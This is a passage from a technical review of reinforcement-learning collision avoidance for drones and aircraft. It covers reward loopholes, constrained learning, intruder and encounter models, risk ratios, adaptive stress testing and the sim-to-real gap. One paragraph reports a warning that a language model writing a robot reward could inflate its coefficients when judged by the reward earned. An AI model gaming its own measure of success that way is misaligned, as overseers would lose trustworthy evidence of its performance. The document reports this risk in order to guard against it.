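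The cosine term, which rewards staying on course, is a more likely explanation. At constant speed, the cosines add up to the progress along the planned course, measured in steps. If that course is straight, the total is the same for a direct flight and a detour to the same target, and only the discount factor makes the detour less rewarding.

With γ = 0.99, a straight flight of 40 steps earns a reward of 33.1, and a detour of 44 steps earns about 32.5. A collision halfway through the straight flight would lose about 15. Ignoring the contour term, the straight route therefore has the higher expected reward as long as its risk of collision is below about 4%. No part of the reward penalizes the drone for passing at 25 instead of 39, so it gains a little by flying closer and loses nothing until it reaches the threshold of 20. Confirming this would require training reMARL with each part of the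 reward removed in turn.

A drone that collides loses only the points it would still have earned, so the loss shrinks during the flight. One step before arrival, it loses at most 1 point from the bonus for staying on course. This bonus turns negative when the drone flies more than 90 degrees off course, as it may have to when it turns back from a blocked path. In that step, a collision scores 0, which is higher than the score for flying safely.

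### Rewards for how a drone flies

Sometimes designers want to change the best policy, because the original reward asks for the wrong thing. ClearNav is an example. Its predecessor charged the drone only for speed directly towards the nearest obstacle, so flying fast past an obstacle at close range was free. Besides the terms for looking ahead and against drifting sideways, Azad and colleagues added a charge for being fast while close, in any direction:

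speed × exp(−2 · (d − δ))

Here d is the clearance and δ is a small safety radius, inside which the exponential stays at 1. Before weighting, the penalty for a drone flying at 5 metres per second is 5 points at a clearance of δ but only 0.7 points one metre farther out.

The new reward terms, together with a wider range of training speeds, cut collisions from 8.2% to 2.9% of flights among fixed obstacles. ClearNav had the higher success rate in 17 of the 18 scenarios and tied in the other. It also flew about 50% faster, mostly because of the wider speed range. When the researchers repeated four scenarios with the same commanded speeds and added only the new speed penalty, collisions fell from 8.4% to 2.6%, so the penalty itself helps. They did not test the other two terms separately.

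In scenes like those used for training, the speed penalty made no measurable difference. The policies trained with and without it both reached the goal about 99% of the time. A team that tested only in such scenes would have concluded that the penalty was useless.

The penalty teaches the drone to slow down near obstacles. This is sensible near a wall, but Azad and colleagues acknowledge that if an obstacle is approaching at 5 metres per second, the safe action may be to speed up and get away. With traffic crossing at that speed, the drone reached its goal in 33% of flights with the penalty and 38% without it. The samples are small, and neither policy was trained with moving obstacles, but the results don't suggest that the penalty helps against them.

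The term that penalises sideways drift closes another loophole. Without it, the drone could satisfy the term for looking ahead while flying partly sideways, towards obstacles the camera does not show, because it can tilt its thrust in any direction regardless of which way it faces. Designers identified and closed both this loophole and the one in Cone's reversal cost. The networks that alerted in nearly every encounter come closer than either to a spectacular exploit like the bicycle's, because constant alerting kept NMACs down but made the system useless to a pilot.

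Loopholes can also appear when software writes the reward. In *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance*, Yao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and revise the reward for a group of robots. They warn that if the language model is judged by the reward the robots earn, it may simply inflate the reward's coefficients. They therefore gave it measurements that do not depend on the reward, including the share of runs without a collision and the number of times a robot came too close to an obstacle. The same precaution makes sense when people write the reward, but reMARL's learning curves show only reward.

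### Limits in place of prices

Constrained learning lets designers set a maximum acceptable collision rate, ε, instead of a penalty for collisions. Training then searches for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within this limit. Designers can compare ε with a safety target, but they can't do this with a penalty of 10 points because points have no meaning outside the simulator.

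The usual method still uses a price but adjusts it automatically:

1. Train the policy for a while on the reward minus λ points for each collision.
2. Measure the collision rate c.
3. Replace λ with λ + η·(c − ε), or with zero if the result is negative. The number η sets how quickly the price changes.
4. Repeat until the policy and λ settle.

If the limit on the collision rate is 0.1%, the measured rate is 2% and η is 100, the penalty for a collision rises by 1.9 points in one round. The penalty keeps rising until the policy takes few enough risky shortcuts to meet the limit, and it falls when the collision rate is below the limit.

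The limit applies to the average collision rate across all encounters. If one encounter in 1,000 is of a rare kind, such as a fast intruder approaching from behind, a policy that collides in all of these and in no others meets a limit of 0.1%. Designers can set a separate limit for each kind of encounter, but only for the kinds they have thought of.

It is also hard to measure whether a policy meets a low collision limit. In a batch of 1,000 episodes, a policy exactly at the 0.1% limit has one collision on average, but often has none or two, so the collision penalty rises and falls by chance. Confirming with 95% confidence that a policy meets a limit of one in a million would take about 3 million episodes without a collision, and every update to the policy makes the earlier episodes less relevant.

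Many algorithms discount collisions as they discount rewards, which loosens the limit on the collision rate. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.1% would allow a true rate of about 0.75% if every collision happened at step 200.

Like a penalty, the limit applies only during training. Even a policy that meets the limit exactly does so only for the simulator's mix of encounters, which depends on how the other aircraft fly.

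## What the other aircraft are assumed to do

A simulator also needs a rule for how the intruder flies. Designers usually choose one of four: the intruder uses the same learned policy as the ownship, moves at random, flies like recorded traffic, or tries to cause a collision. They choose once for training and again for testing. The designers of ACAS X, for example, optimised it against an intruder that accelerates at random, then tested it against a statistical model of real traffic. Huang and colleagues trained and tested reMARL against the same kind of obstacle, so their test can't show how much the policy depends on the intruder's behaviour.

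### Intruders with the same policy

A policy that does well against copies of itself can probably keep a fleet of identical drones apart. It may not do as well against other operators' drones, because drones that learn together can come to rely on a convention that other drones don't follow.

Suppose two drones meet head-on at the same height, and the simulator records a collision below 20 metres. Each has learned to turn right and move 12 metres off its line. They are flying in opposite directions, so their right turns take them to opposite sides, and they pass 24 metres apart. A wider detour would only lose reward, so neither learns to make one. The same drone then meets strangers:

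| The other drone | Distance when they pass |
|---|---|
| moves 12 m to its right, as in training | 24 m |
| flies straight on | 12 m |
| moves 12 m to its left | 0 m |

The drone has no collisions when tested against copies of itself, but it collides with each of the two strangers every time. A drone that detects the stranger's course might still correct its own, but it has not been trained to do this and may detect the course too late.

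In a head-on encounter, turning right has no advantage over turning left, so each training run settles on one of them by chance. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the same example with robots, which would crash half the time if they came from separate training runs. If ten companies with equally large fleets each train their own policy, about nine in ten encounters are between aircraft from different companies. About half of these aircraft would collide when they meet head-on, so about 45% of all head-on encounters would end in a collision, even though every company's own tests showed none.

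The habit of turning the same way can also fail within a single fleet. Katz and colleagues explain that two aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way, but when one overtakes the other, they should turn opposite ways. If both drones move 12 metres to the right during an overtake, the faster one is still directly behind the slower one.

Some policies handle unfamiliar agents better than this example suggests. *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a policy trained on pairs of agents that follow the same strategy. In one demonstration, an agent using this policy steered further left than usual to avoid one that kept going straight. In *Towards Optimally Decentralized Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), six robots that had trained only with robots using the same policy avoided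 two fast ones travelling in straight lines. But each result is a single demonstration, and an intruder that moves in a straight line is the easiest kind to predict.

In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, four simulated ground robots collided in 3% of runs when all of them used the learned policy, and in 19% when two of them ignored the others and headed for their goals. With eight robots, the rates were 6% and 19%. Most of the collisions with uncooperative robots were probably avoidable, though the paper presents these results as evidence of robustness. In the same tests, an older policy that receives the positions of all the robots had collision rates of 5% with four robots and zero with eight. The new policy also depends on messages in a code that the robots learn together, which another operator's robot would not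 have learned. Without messages, a version of the policy collided in 69% of the four-robot runs even when every robot cooperated.

In the Dallas simulations from *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, two companies fly ten drones each, and any approach within 100 metres counts as an NMAC. The results with identical aircraft show how unevenly learning helped:

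| NMACs per run | Hand-written rule | Learned policies |
|---|---|---|
| Within a company | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Between companies | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Learning removed most of the conflicts between drones from the same company but few of those between drones from different companies. The routes may explain part of this, because they merge the two companies' traffic at two points, while drones from the same company mostly follow each other. However, the two policies trained alongside each other, so each had thousands of runs in which to adapt to the other, which would not be true of companies whose drones first met in service.

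### Agreeing on a side

Crewed aircraft coordinate avoidance through radio messages. When two aircraft with TCAS or ACAS X meet, the one with the lower transponder address picks its manoeuvre first and sends the other a restriction such as "Do Not Climb" or "Do Not Turn Left". The other then picks the best manoeuvre the restriction allows. Katz and colleagues note that the two aircraft could do better by pooling their sensor data and choosing both manoeuvres together, but this takes more communication and works poorly when the data are uncertain.

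Coordinating climbs and descents is simple, because one aircraft should always go up and the other down. The right combination of turns depends on the geometry and is not obvious when paths cross. ACAS Xu therefore has a separate table, computed in advance, that the leader uses to choose which restriction to send. Coordination helps only if both aircraft have the equipment and follow its advisories, and the Tupolev's crew over Überlingen did not follow theirs.

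When aircraft have no radio link, a different training method can help them coordinate. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) trains a policy with partners whose behaviour is randomly relabelled. In the drone example, a partner that has learned to turn right would turn left in half of the encounters. Turning right would then fail half the time, so training would favour a response that works with either partner, such as both drones braking to a stop, even if it takes longer. In the card game Hanabi, the method raised scores with independently trained partners and, in preliminary results, with people.

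Treutlein and colleagues proved that this method can fail when several equally good but incompatible solutions remain, because separate training runs again end up with one or another by chance. They propose a common tie-breaking rule that everyone has to adopt beforehand. A published rule of the air serves the same purpose for aircraft, provided that the drones have learned to follow it.

### Intruders that move at random

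An intruder that moves at random shares no behavior patterns with the ownship, so a policy that does well against it must be reacting to what the intruder does, at least for the movements that the simulator generates, which can be very unlike real flight.

A simulated intruder that turns left or right with equal probability every second wobbles around a straight line and almost never makes a long turn in one direction. At the standard rate of 3 degrees a second, an aircraft takes 30 seconds to turn 90 degrees, and the chance of the simulated intruder choosing left 30 times in a row is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. A policy trained against this intruder may learn that a turning aircraft will soon straighten out, which is wrong for an aircraft turning to land.

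The other aircraft's starting positions matter as much as their movements. In reMARL, every obstacle starts on the side of the square opposite the drones, so the policy gets little or no training on aircraft that approach from behind.

*Reinforcement Learning for UAV Adaptive Conflict Detection and Resolution with VFR-dominated Aircraft* (2026) trains a drone against simulated aircraft flying under visual flight rules, whose pilots keep their distance by eye. These aircraft behave unpredictably but keep to speeds they could really fly. The policy also receives warning signals and a record of recent avoidance manoeuvres. According to the paper, the trained drone consistently avoids collisions, even when an aircraft intrudes suddenly. The simulated traffic is more realistic than reMARL's obstacles, but pilots are unpredictable in a different way from random noise, because they make long, deliberate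 manoeuvres for reasons the drone can't observe.

*Simulation-Driven Approach to Evaluate a Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation System* (2026) removes the randomness. A helicopter crosses a simulated Bristol in a straight line at a height of 100 metres and never reacts to the drone. In dry weather, the drone avoided it in 92% of runs at 15 metres per second and in 85% at 25. With an intruder this predictable and the same starting positions in every run, even the 8% failure rate at the lower speed is high.

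A faster intruder leaves less time to react. *Resilient multi agent reinforcement learning* (2026) simulates drones among airliners and private aircraft and concludes that resolving conflicts from the ground remains hazardous when the system can't look far enough ahead.

### Encounter models

An encounter model generates intruders from statistics of real flights. Katz and colleagues describe how researchers build one:

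1. They search radar tracks for occasions when two aircraft came close. The models that preceded ACAS X used nine months of tracks covering much of the continental United States.
2. They extract quantities such as height, speed, climb rate and turn rate.
3. They fit a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked probability tables that preserves the connections between these quantities. For example, aircraft at greater heights tend to fly faster.
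4. They fit a second network that gives the probability of each value one moment later, given the values now.

The computer produces a new encounter by drawing a starting situation from the first network and then applying the second one repeatedly to move the aircraft forward. The second network can produce long manoeuvres. If a turning aircraft has a 95% chance of still turning a second later, about one turn in five lasts 30 seconds or more.

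A *correlated* model generates both aircraft together, because an air traffic controller may already have influenced both flight paths. An *uncorrelated* model generates each aircraft separately and then places them near each other, as if they had met by chance. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airspace Encounter Models Overview* treats encounters with small drones as uncorrelated because no traffic management service for them was in wide use as of October 2019. It adds that such a service could create correlation. A delivery company that sends all its drones along the same few routes could also do so.

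A policy that does well in encounters from such a model should do well in traffic that resembles the recorded traffic. This is a serious restriction for drones, because *Processing of Crowdsourced Observations of Aircraft in a High Performance Computing Environment* (2020) notes that many existing models were not designed for crewed aircraft in the places where drones are likely to fly. To address this, the paper proposes building new models from the positions that aircraft broadcast by radio, as recorded by a community network of ground receivers.

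*Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (Weinert, 2019) uses maps to study encounters between two drones, because drones were not routinely flying beyond their operators' sight and there was little traffic to record. Inspection drones follow power lines, pipelines, railways and roads, so they could meet where these lie close together. Weinert put a point every 500 feet along such features in 15 US states and Puerto Rico, and compared about 2.7 trillion pairs of points. The average distance from a point on one feature to the nearest point on another ranged from 1.7 nautical miles in Rhode Island to 10.7 in Nevada.

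The directions between these points gave no reason to favour any one angle of approach, which is an argument against starting all obstacles on one side, as reMARL does. But the maps show only where drones could meet, not how often they do or how they would then fly.

### The risk ratio

To calculate a risk ratio, analysts simulate the same set of encounters with and without the avoidance system and divide the first NMAC probability by the second. A ratio of 1 means that the system makes no difference, and 0 means that it prevents every NMAC. Suppose a drone flies 10,000 simulated encounters each way:

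| | NMAC without the system | No NMAC without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC with the system | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| No NMAC with the system | 375 | 9,585 | 9,960 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The risk ratio is 40/400, or 0.10, so the system reduces NMACs by 90%. But 15 of the remaining 40 are *induced*, meaning the system caused them by turning the drone into the path of an intruder that would otherwise have passed safely. The other 25 are *unresolved*, meaning they would have happened without the system too. The risk ratio adds the two kinds together, so they are worth reporting separately, as 0.0625 for unresolved NMACs and 0.0375 for induced ones.

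Separating unresolved from induced NMACs matters because induced ones arise in encounters that would otherwise have been harmless, and these may make up a larger share of encounters in service than in the test. In this test, 4% of encounters would have led to an NMAC without the system. Suppose the figure in service is only 4 in 10,000, and the system performs as it did in the test. It then fails to resolve 6.25% of those 4, which is 0.25 NMACs on average, and induces an NMAC in 0.156% of the other 9,996 encounters, which is 15.6. The total is about 16 instead of 4, a risk ratio of about 4, so the system makes flying more dangerous. The real increase would probably be smaller, because many of the extra harmless encounters would be too distant to trigger a manoeuvre. Even so, a risk ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of encounters used to calculate it.

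The risk ratio also depends on the intruder's equipment. TCAS is estimated to reduce collision risk 8-fold when one aircraft has it and 62-fold when both do, which gives ratios of 0.125 and 0.016. If the two kinds of encounter are equally common and equally dangerous without TCAS, the average ratio is 0.07, and nearly 90% of the remaining collisions involve an aircraft without TCAS. A drone company that tests only against its own equipped fleet would therefore leave out most of its collision risk.

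All these estimates require many simulations when NMACs are rare. Katz and colleagues point out that measuring an NMAC probability of one in a billion takes billions of simulated encounters. *Importance sampling* reduces the number by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and giving each one less weight. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a sudden turn towards the drone. The analysts simulate 1,000 encounters and include such a turn in 500 of them, so each of those 500 gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 50 of them end in an NMAC and none of the other encounters do, the estimated probability is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 1,000 encounters would include about one sudden turn and probably no NMAC.

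### The worst intruder and the likeliest failure

The most demanding assumption is that the intruder behaves like the worst-case pursuer in the reachability game. If the model is right, a policy that escapes this pursuer can escape any real intruder with the same abilities, but a failure to escape is much less informative. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that collision, so it can't be used to judge how well someone drives.

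Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. It uses reinforcement learning to train a program that controls the surroundings, such as the movements of the other aircraft, and gets a high score when the avoidance system fails. At each step, the program's score also includes the logarithm of the probability that an encounter model assigns to its chosen movement. If a run ends without an NMAC, the program loses more points the farther apart the aircraft stayed, which guides the search towards closer passes.

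Adding logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely path to an NMAC gets the best score. For example, four mild turns with a probability of one in ten each have a combined probability of one in 10,000, so they score higher than a single violent swerve with a probability of one in a million.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X. The FAA supplied these as finished programs, and the search had no access to their inner workings. Every aircraft carried the system and had perfect sensors. The pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not carrying out an instruction.

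The search found an NMAC from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. Random sampling found none in the same computing time. The search steers towards failure, so its results are not failure rates. In about 6 million ordinary encounters from the same model of two-aircraft traffic, a later version of ACAS X had 1.7 NMACs per 10,000 encounters, compared with 2.2 for TCAS.

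Most of the failures happened only when several unlikely events coincided. In one, the two aircraft crossed in height during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot first flew against the instruction, or an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards the other just before they passed. Lee and colleagues think such sudden manoeuvres are even rarer in reality than in their model. ACAS X could guard against them by alerting earlier, but it would then also alert in many harmless encounters.

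The most important failure with three aircraft came from the coordination messages. Each message concerns only two aircraft, so a third can receive contradictory restrictions. Normally, that aircraft stays level while the others climb or descend around it. The search found cases in which all three received contradictory messages, flew at the same vertical rate and came together. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it. It matters for swarms because encounters among three or more drones would be far more common.

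A second experiment searched for encounters in which ACAS X has an NMAC and TCAS does not. The search found such encounters from 10 of 2,700 starting situations, and found encounters in which only TCAS has an NMAC from 22. ACAS X waits longer before it alerts, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. So a system that is safer on average can still have NMACs that its predecessor would have prevented, and the risk ratio alone does not identify those encounters.

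The search can find nothing even when the system has a failure. The method also depends on the probabilities in the encounter model, which determine which failures count as likely. It needs only a simulator, not knowledge of the system's inner workings, so it would work on a neural network such as reMARL's. Someone would first have to specify how likely each obstacle movement is, and there are few recordings of encounters between drones from which to estimate this.

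## From the simulator to real flight

A simulated encounter can only reveal failures that the simulator can produce. If the simulated drone turns the moment it gets a command, detects every obstacle and flies in still air, a policy can come to depend on all three. It then behaves differently on a real aircraft, a difference called the *sim-to-real gap*. Many effects that simple simulators leave out are small, but a policy that passes close to its collision threshold has little room for them.

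### Slow responses and delays

A simulator that treats a quadrotor as a point ignores the time the aircraft needs to change its motor speeds and tilt, so a policy trained in it may swerve too late. In *NavRL++*, Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026) trained one policy to steer both quadrotors and walking robots past obstacles. To cover machines of different weights, they varied the strength of the simulated speed controller by 40% up or down. The time needed to reach a new speed then ranged from 0.32 to 1.12 seconds. If the drone approaches its new speed exponentially, a sidestep at 2 metres per second leaves it about 0.3 metres short of the intended position with the fastest response and 1 metre short with the slowest.

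Delay has a similar effect. Sensors take time to produce a reading and software takes time to find the obstacles in it, while the obstacles keep moving. *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) based its simulated delays on measurements from the onboard computer of a 25-centimetre quadrotor. The policy received data about the drone's own movement and about obstacles 0.1 seconds late, and data about other drones 0.2 seconds late. In 0.2 seconds, two drones flying at each other, each at 10 metres per second, get 4 metres closer. If reMARL's distances are in metres, such a delay would use up most of its margin of 4.78 above the collision threshold.

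A fast network removes only part of the delay between sensing and acting. Xu and colleagues' network takes 4.1 milliseconds to make a decision, but they allow for up to 100 milliseconds before the data reach it and up to 40 before the command takes effect. reMARL's reaction time of 6 milliseconds is therefore probably a small part of the time a real drone would need. Training with a realistic delay can teach a policy to allow for it instead of steering away from where the obstacle used to be.

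Choosing commands too rarely also reduces safety. NavRL++ reached its goal in 88% of simulated runs among moving obstacles when it chose 50 commands a second, 82% when it chose 5 and 73% when it chose 2.

### Blind spots, drift and lost messages

Simulators often give the policy the position of everything nearby, but real sensors have limited range and gaps in their view. In *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) flew Crazyflies, research quadrotors that are 9 centimetres across and weigh 47 grams with their sensors. Each carried four distance sensors with a 45-degree view, so half of its surroundings were out of view. The sensors had a range of 2 metres and gave readings 15 times a second. At 2 metres per second, the drone flies 13 centimetres between readings, more than its own width.

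Choi and colleagues used a LiDAR laser scanner that covers every horizontal direction, but only from 7 degrees below the horizontal to 52 degrees above it. A neighbouring drone 5 metres away disappears from view if it flies more than 0.6 metres below the scanner. The training reward therefore includes points for staying level and keeping to the leader's height. When the researchers removed these points, the success rate in simulation fell from 97–100% to 3–11%, because the drones drifted out of each other's view.

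The laser scanner also can't reliably detect a drone of this size beyond about 10 metres, because too few laser points hit it. Two drones flying towards each other, each at 10 metres per second, cover that distance in half a second.

A drone's estimate of its own position can also be wrong. Satellite positioning works poorly indoors and under trees, so LEARN's drones use a downward-facing optical sensor that measures how fast the ground passes below. The software adds up these speeds to estimate the drone's position, so errors accumulate. If the measured speed is 2% too low, the estimate is off by 20 centimetres after a flight of 10 metres. This can cause a collision when drones avoid each other by exchanging positions, because every message contains the sender's error. Choi's drones avoid this problem by measuring the distance to their neighbours directly.

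LEARN's drones depend entirely on radio messages to avoid each other. Their simulated distance readings never included other drones, so on the real drones the software replaces any reading of a neighbour with the maximum of 2 metres. Each drone broadcasts its position and velocity 50 times a second. Chiu and colleagues simulated rates as low as 5 messages a second and found no clear effect. When eight simulated drones had to swap places, all of them arrived without a collision in 51% of runs at the normal rate and 49% at the slowest.

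This result offers limited reassurance because the test was mild. The drones flew at about 0.5 metres per second, so two of them meeting head-on came only 20 centimetres closer between messages. At 10 metres per second each, they would come 4 metres closer. Infrequent but regular messages are also easier to cope with than lost ones, because interference can block a radio for several seconds. Chiu and colleagues warn that a sudden change of speed, for example after hitting an obstacle, could raise the risk of collision when messages are infrequent.

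### Wind and downwash

Wind can carry a drone out of the gap that its policy has chosen. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (Tayal, 2026) presents a simulator that includes several effects of moving air. In one example, a simulated Crazyflie tries to hover with some turbulence and a steady wind of 0.9 metres per second, which a weather report would call light air. Its conventional controller can't fully cancel the steady push, so the drone drifts downwind at roughly 0.1 metres per second and is about a metre away after ten seconds.

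A drone also pushes air down onto anything below it. In Tayal's simulator, this *downwash* exerts a force (in newtons) of

F = 2267 · (r / 4h)² · exp(−½ · (x / w)²), with w = 0.16h − 0.11

Here r is the radius of a propeller, h is the height of the upper drone above the lower one, x is the sideways distance between them and w is the width of the stream of air, all in metres. The constants are for a Crazyflie, which weighs 27 grams without extra sensors and has propellers with a radius of 2.3 centimetres. When it flies one metre directly below another drone, the air pushes it down with a force of 0.077 newtons, or 29% of its weight. If its controller doesn't respond for 0.3 seconds, it drops 13 centimetres and may hit the ground or a third drone. If it is also 10 centimetres to the side, the force is only 4% of its weight.

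Halving the height difference quadruples the force on a drone directly below. At half a metre, the force exceeds the drone's weight, and hovering takes nearly all the thrust its motors can produce. Adding an effect to a simulator helps only as far as the model of that effect is accurate, and this formula can't be right at every height. The width w shrinks to zero at a height difference of 69 centimetres, so the formula gives no force there on a drone even slightly to one side.

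### Which omissions matter most

Xu and colleagues compared several of these effects in one experiment. They trained a policy in a simulator without disturbances, then added one disturbance at a time. The test area measured 40 by 40 metres and contained 300 to 400 fixed obstacles and 60 to 100 moving ones. The moving obstacles flew at up to 1.5 metres per second and changed direction at least every two seconds.

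| Disturbance | Size | Drop in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detections | 30% chance of losing a moving obstacle | more than 5% |
| Sensor noise | random errors | about 1 to 3% |
| Late sensor data | up to 0.1 seconds | about 1 to 3% |
| Late commands | up to 0.04 seconds | about 1 to 3% |
| Different control response | 40% weaker to 40% stronger | about 1 to 3% |
| All together | | more than 10%, or 15% in the densest scenes |

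Missed detections reduced the success rate more than any other disturbance, while noise had the largest effect on smoothness. With all the disturbances combined, the drone changed its speed about 2.5 times as much as in the undisturbed simulator.

This ranking depends on the size of each disturbance. The 30% rate of missed detections is a cautious estimate for software that looks for moving objects such as pedestrians. Choi and colleagues put reflective tape on their drones, and their software detected every neighbour within the scanner's field of view, so missed detections would matter much less in their setup. Delay would matter more at higher speeds. In 0.14 seconds, a drone flies 28 centimetres at 2 metres per second, the top speed in Xu's test, but 1.4 metres at 10 metres per second.

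The experiment may also underestimate the danger of missed detections. If the simulator hides an obstacle with probability 0.3 at each step, independently of earlier steps, the chance of hiding it five times in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. In reality, a person behind a pillar stays hidden until they or the drone moves.

Tayal instead says that the most important effects missing from simulators of small quadrotors are usually slow motor response and delayed commands. This recommendation is based on experience rather than measurement. It doesn't necessarily contradict Xu's ranking, because Xu's policy only chooses a velocity and leaves the tilt and motors to a conventional flight controller. A policy that controls the motors itself has to cope with their delay directly.

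### Richer simulators and random variation

Developers can add the missing effects to a simulator, but detailed simulators tend to be slow, and learning needs many flights. Tayal, who developed a competing simulator, reviews the main options. The most widely used simulator for learning, gym-pybullet-drones, handles several drones and includes drag, downwash and the extra lift near the ground, but it runs on an older and slower physics engine. Flightmare produces realistic camera images but was designed for single drones. OmniDrones, which Choi and colleagues used, runs many simulations at once on a graphics processor but requires NVIDIA's software. Tayal's simulator lets users switch most air effects on and off, and its fast version runs 4,096 simulations at once by default.

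Developers can also train a policy in a fast simulator and then test it in a more detailed one. Gazebo, a common choice for this test, can run the same autopilot software as the real drone. Xu and colleagues' policy succeeded in 81 to 94 of 100 runs among moving obstacles in Gazebo, compared with 84 to 92% in the simulator where it was trained. Such a test can show whether a policy depends on the details of one simulator, but it can't reveal an effect that both simulators leave out.

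No simulator will match a particular drone exactly, so developers also use domain randomisation. For a Crazyflie, Tayal suggests varying the mass by ±20%, the thrust by ±15% and the drag by ±30%, with a motor lag of 5 to 50 milliseconds, a command delay of up to 50 milliseconds and wind of up to 1 metre per second. Tayal also recommends simulating sensor errors that stay the same throughout a flight, because a policy can't average these out.

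Xu and colleagues found that training with random variation can make a policy worse. They took two policies trained in an undisturbed simulator and trained both further with all the disturbances in the table. One was a transformer, a network that can process a sequence, and received the last two seconds of observations. Its success rate in disturbed tests rose from 90.5% to 94.1%. The other was a simpler convolutional network that received only the current observation, and its success rate fell from 92.9% to 77.3%.

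The policy without memory did about as well as before among moving obstacles, with 86% success, but its success rate fell from 99% to 69% in scenes where all obstacles were fixed. Unlike a policy with memory, it can't recall an obstacle that has briefly disappeared, but that doesn't easily explain why it got worse only in the fixed scenes. Perhaps it had learned that when it detects no moving obstacles, some are probably hidden, and became too cautious to arrive in time. A team that tested only among moving obstacles would have missed this drop.

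### Commands and sensor inputs that transfer

Developers can also narrow the gap by leaving part of the flying to conventional software. Choi's policy, like Xu's, chooses just a velocity, so the simulator only has to reproduce how well a standard autopilot follows a velocity command. Xu and colleagues could therefore use the same policy on a quadrotor and a four-legged robot without adjusting it for either.

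At high speed, a velocity command can require a manoeuvre that the drone can't fly. The policy in *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* therefore commands thrust and rotation directly, and has flown outdoors at up to 7.5 metres per second. To make this work, its developers first had to match the simulated drone's response to the real drone's. LEARN's policy goes further and sets the thrust of each motor. Since no two drones are quite alike, Chiu and colleagues varied the simulated dynamics during training instead of measuring each drone.

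Simplified sensor inputs help with the move to real flight because a simulated camera image rarely looks like a real one, whereas a distance of 3 metres is the same in simulation and in reality. NavRL++ converts camera or LiDAR data into 144 distances in fixed directions around the drone, cut off at 4 metres, plus the position, speed and size of up to five moving obstacles. Choi and colleagues reduce the laser scan to a grid of 72 by 12 cells.

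The policy can't avoid obstacles that are lost when the sensor data is simplified. LEARN keeps only the middle row of each sensor's 8-by-8 image, because every obstacle in its simulator reaches from floor to ceiling. The policy could therefore miss a table top or a low branch. NavRL++ uses distances in directions 10 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of 70 centimetres between neighbouring directions at a range of 4 metres. Its policy has trouble in passages with less than 10 to 20 centimetres of clearance on each side, which Xu and colleagues attribute to these gaps.

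### Four flight tests

Learned policies from four recent projects have flown on real drones without any further training after the simulator, which is known as *zero-shot transfer*. The newest are Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, and Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control*. (Xu and colleagues also flew NavRL++, but with a safety filter that could correct its commands, and they did not count the flights.)

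| | Chiu and colleagues (LEARN) | Choi and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | up to 6 Crazyflies | 5 quadrotors, 25 cm | 1 quadrotor | up to 16, Crazyflies and larger quadrotors |
| Place | warehouse, outdoors | 2 indoor and 3 outdoor sites | indoors | indoors, garage, open ground, woodland |
| Speed | up to 2 m/s | not given | trained with a limit of 1 m/s | up to 2 m/s in a race |
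| Position data | onboard optical sensor, radio between drones | onboard LiDAR, no messages | external cameras, known obstacles | source not given in the main text, messages between drones |
| Flights | not given | 5 | about 10, plus a 12-leg circuit | not given in the main text |
| Failures | "near zero" collisions | no collisions | 8 cm inside an obstacle on one leg | no collisions reported |

LEARN has the most modest hardware, with the policy, the sensor processing and the radio running on a single chip with 192 kilobytes of working memory. The drones flew 10-metre straight lines through six obstacle layouts, and groups of four swapped places through gaps as narrow as 30 centimetres. When their planned paths led diagonally through the sensors' blind spots, the drones instead moved sideways in directions the sensors covered.

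Chiu and colleagues don't say how many flights they made or how many collisions they count as "near zero". Their simulation results were worse. With eight drones, the whole group flew the straight course without a collision in 88% of 50 runs, and swapped places successfully in 48%. The real flights may have been easier because they used fewer drones, or there may have been too few flights to show the same failures. At an 88% success rate, six flights in a row would all succeed 46% of the time.

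The leader of Choi's swarm is given the destination and steers with a conventional planner. The four followers use the learned policy and are given neither the destination nor the leader's identity. The swarm made one flight at each of the five sites without a collision, defined as two drones' centres coming within 40 centimetres of each other or a drone coming within 20 centimetres of an obstacle. In simulation, the swarm succeeded in 97 of 100 flights through a simplified forest and 72 of 100 through a more realistic one, so one successful flight through a real grove is weak evidence.

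The swarm was also clearly looser in these flights than in simulation, a sign of the sim-to-real gap that a collision count doesn't show. The average distance from the middle of the swarm to the farthest drone was between 1.4 and 1.6 metres in simulation and between 2.3 and 2.9 metres in the real flights. The training reward begins to penalise a drone for straying at 2 metres. The drones' directions of flight also agreed less. Differences between the real and simulated sites may explain part of this. The drones didn't get much closer to each other, so the looser formation did no harm in these five flights. It might do harm in a larger swarm or a narrower passage, because a wider group has less room and its members lose sight of each other more easily.

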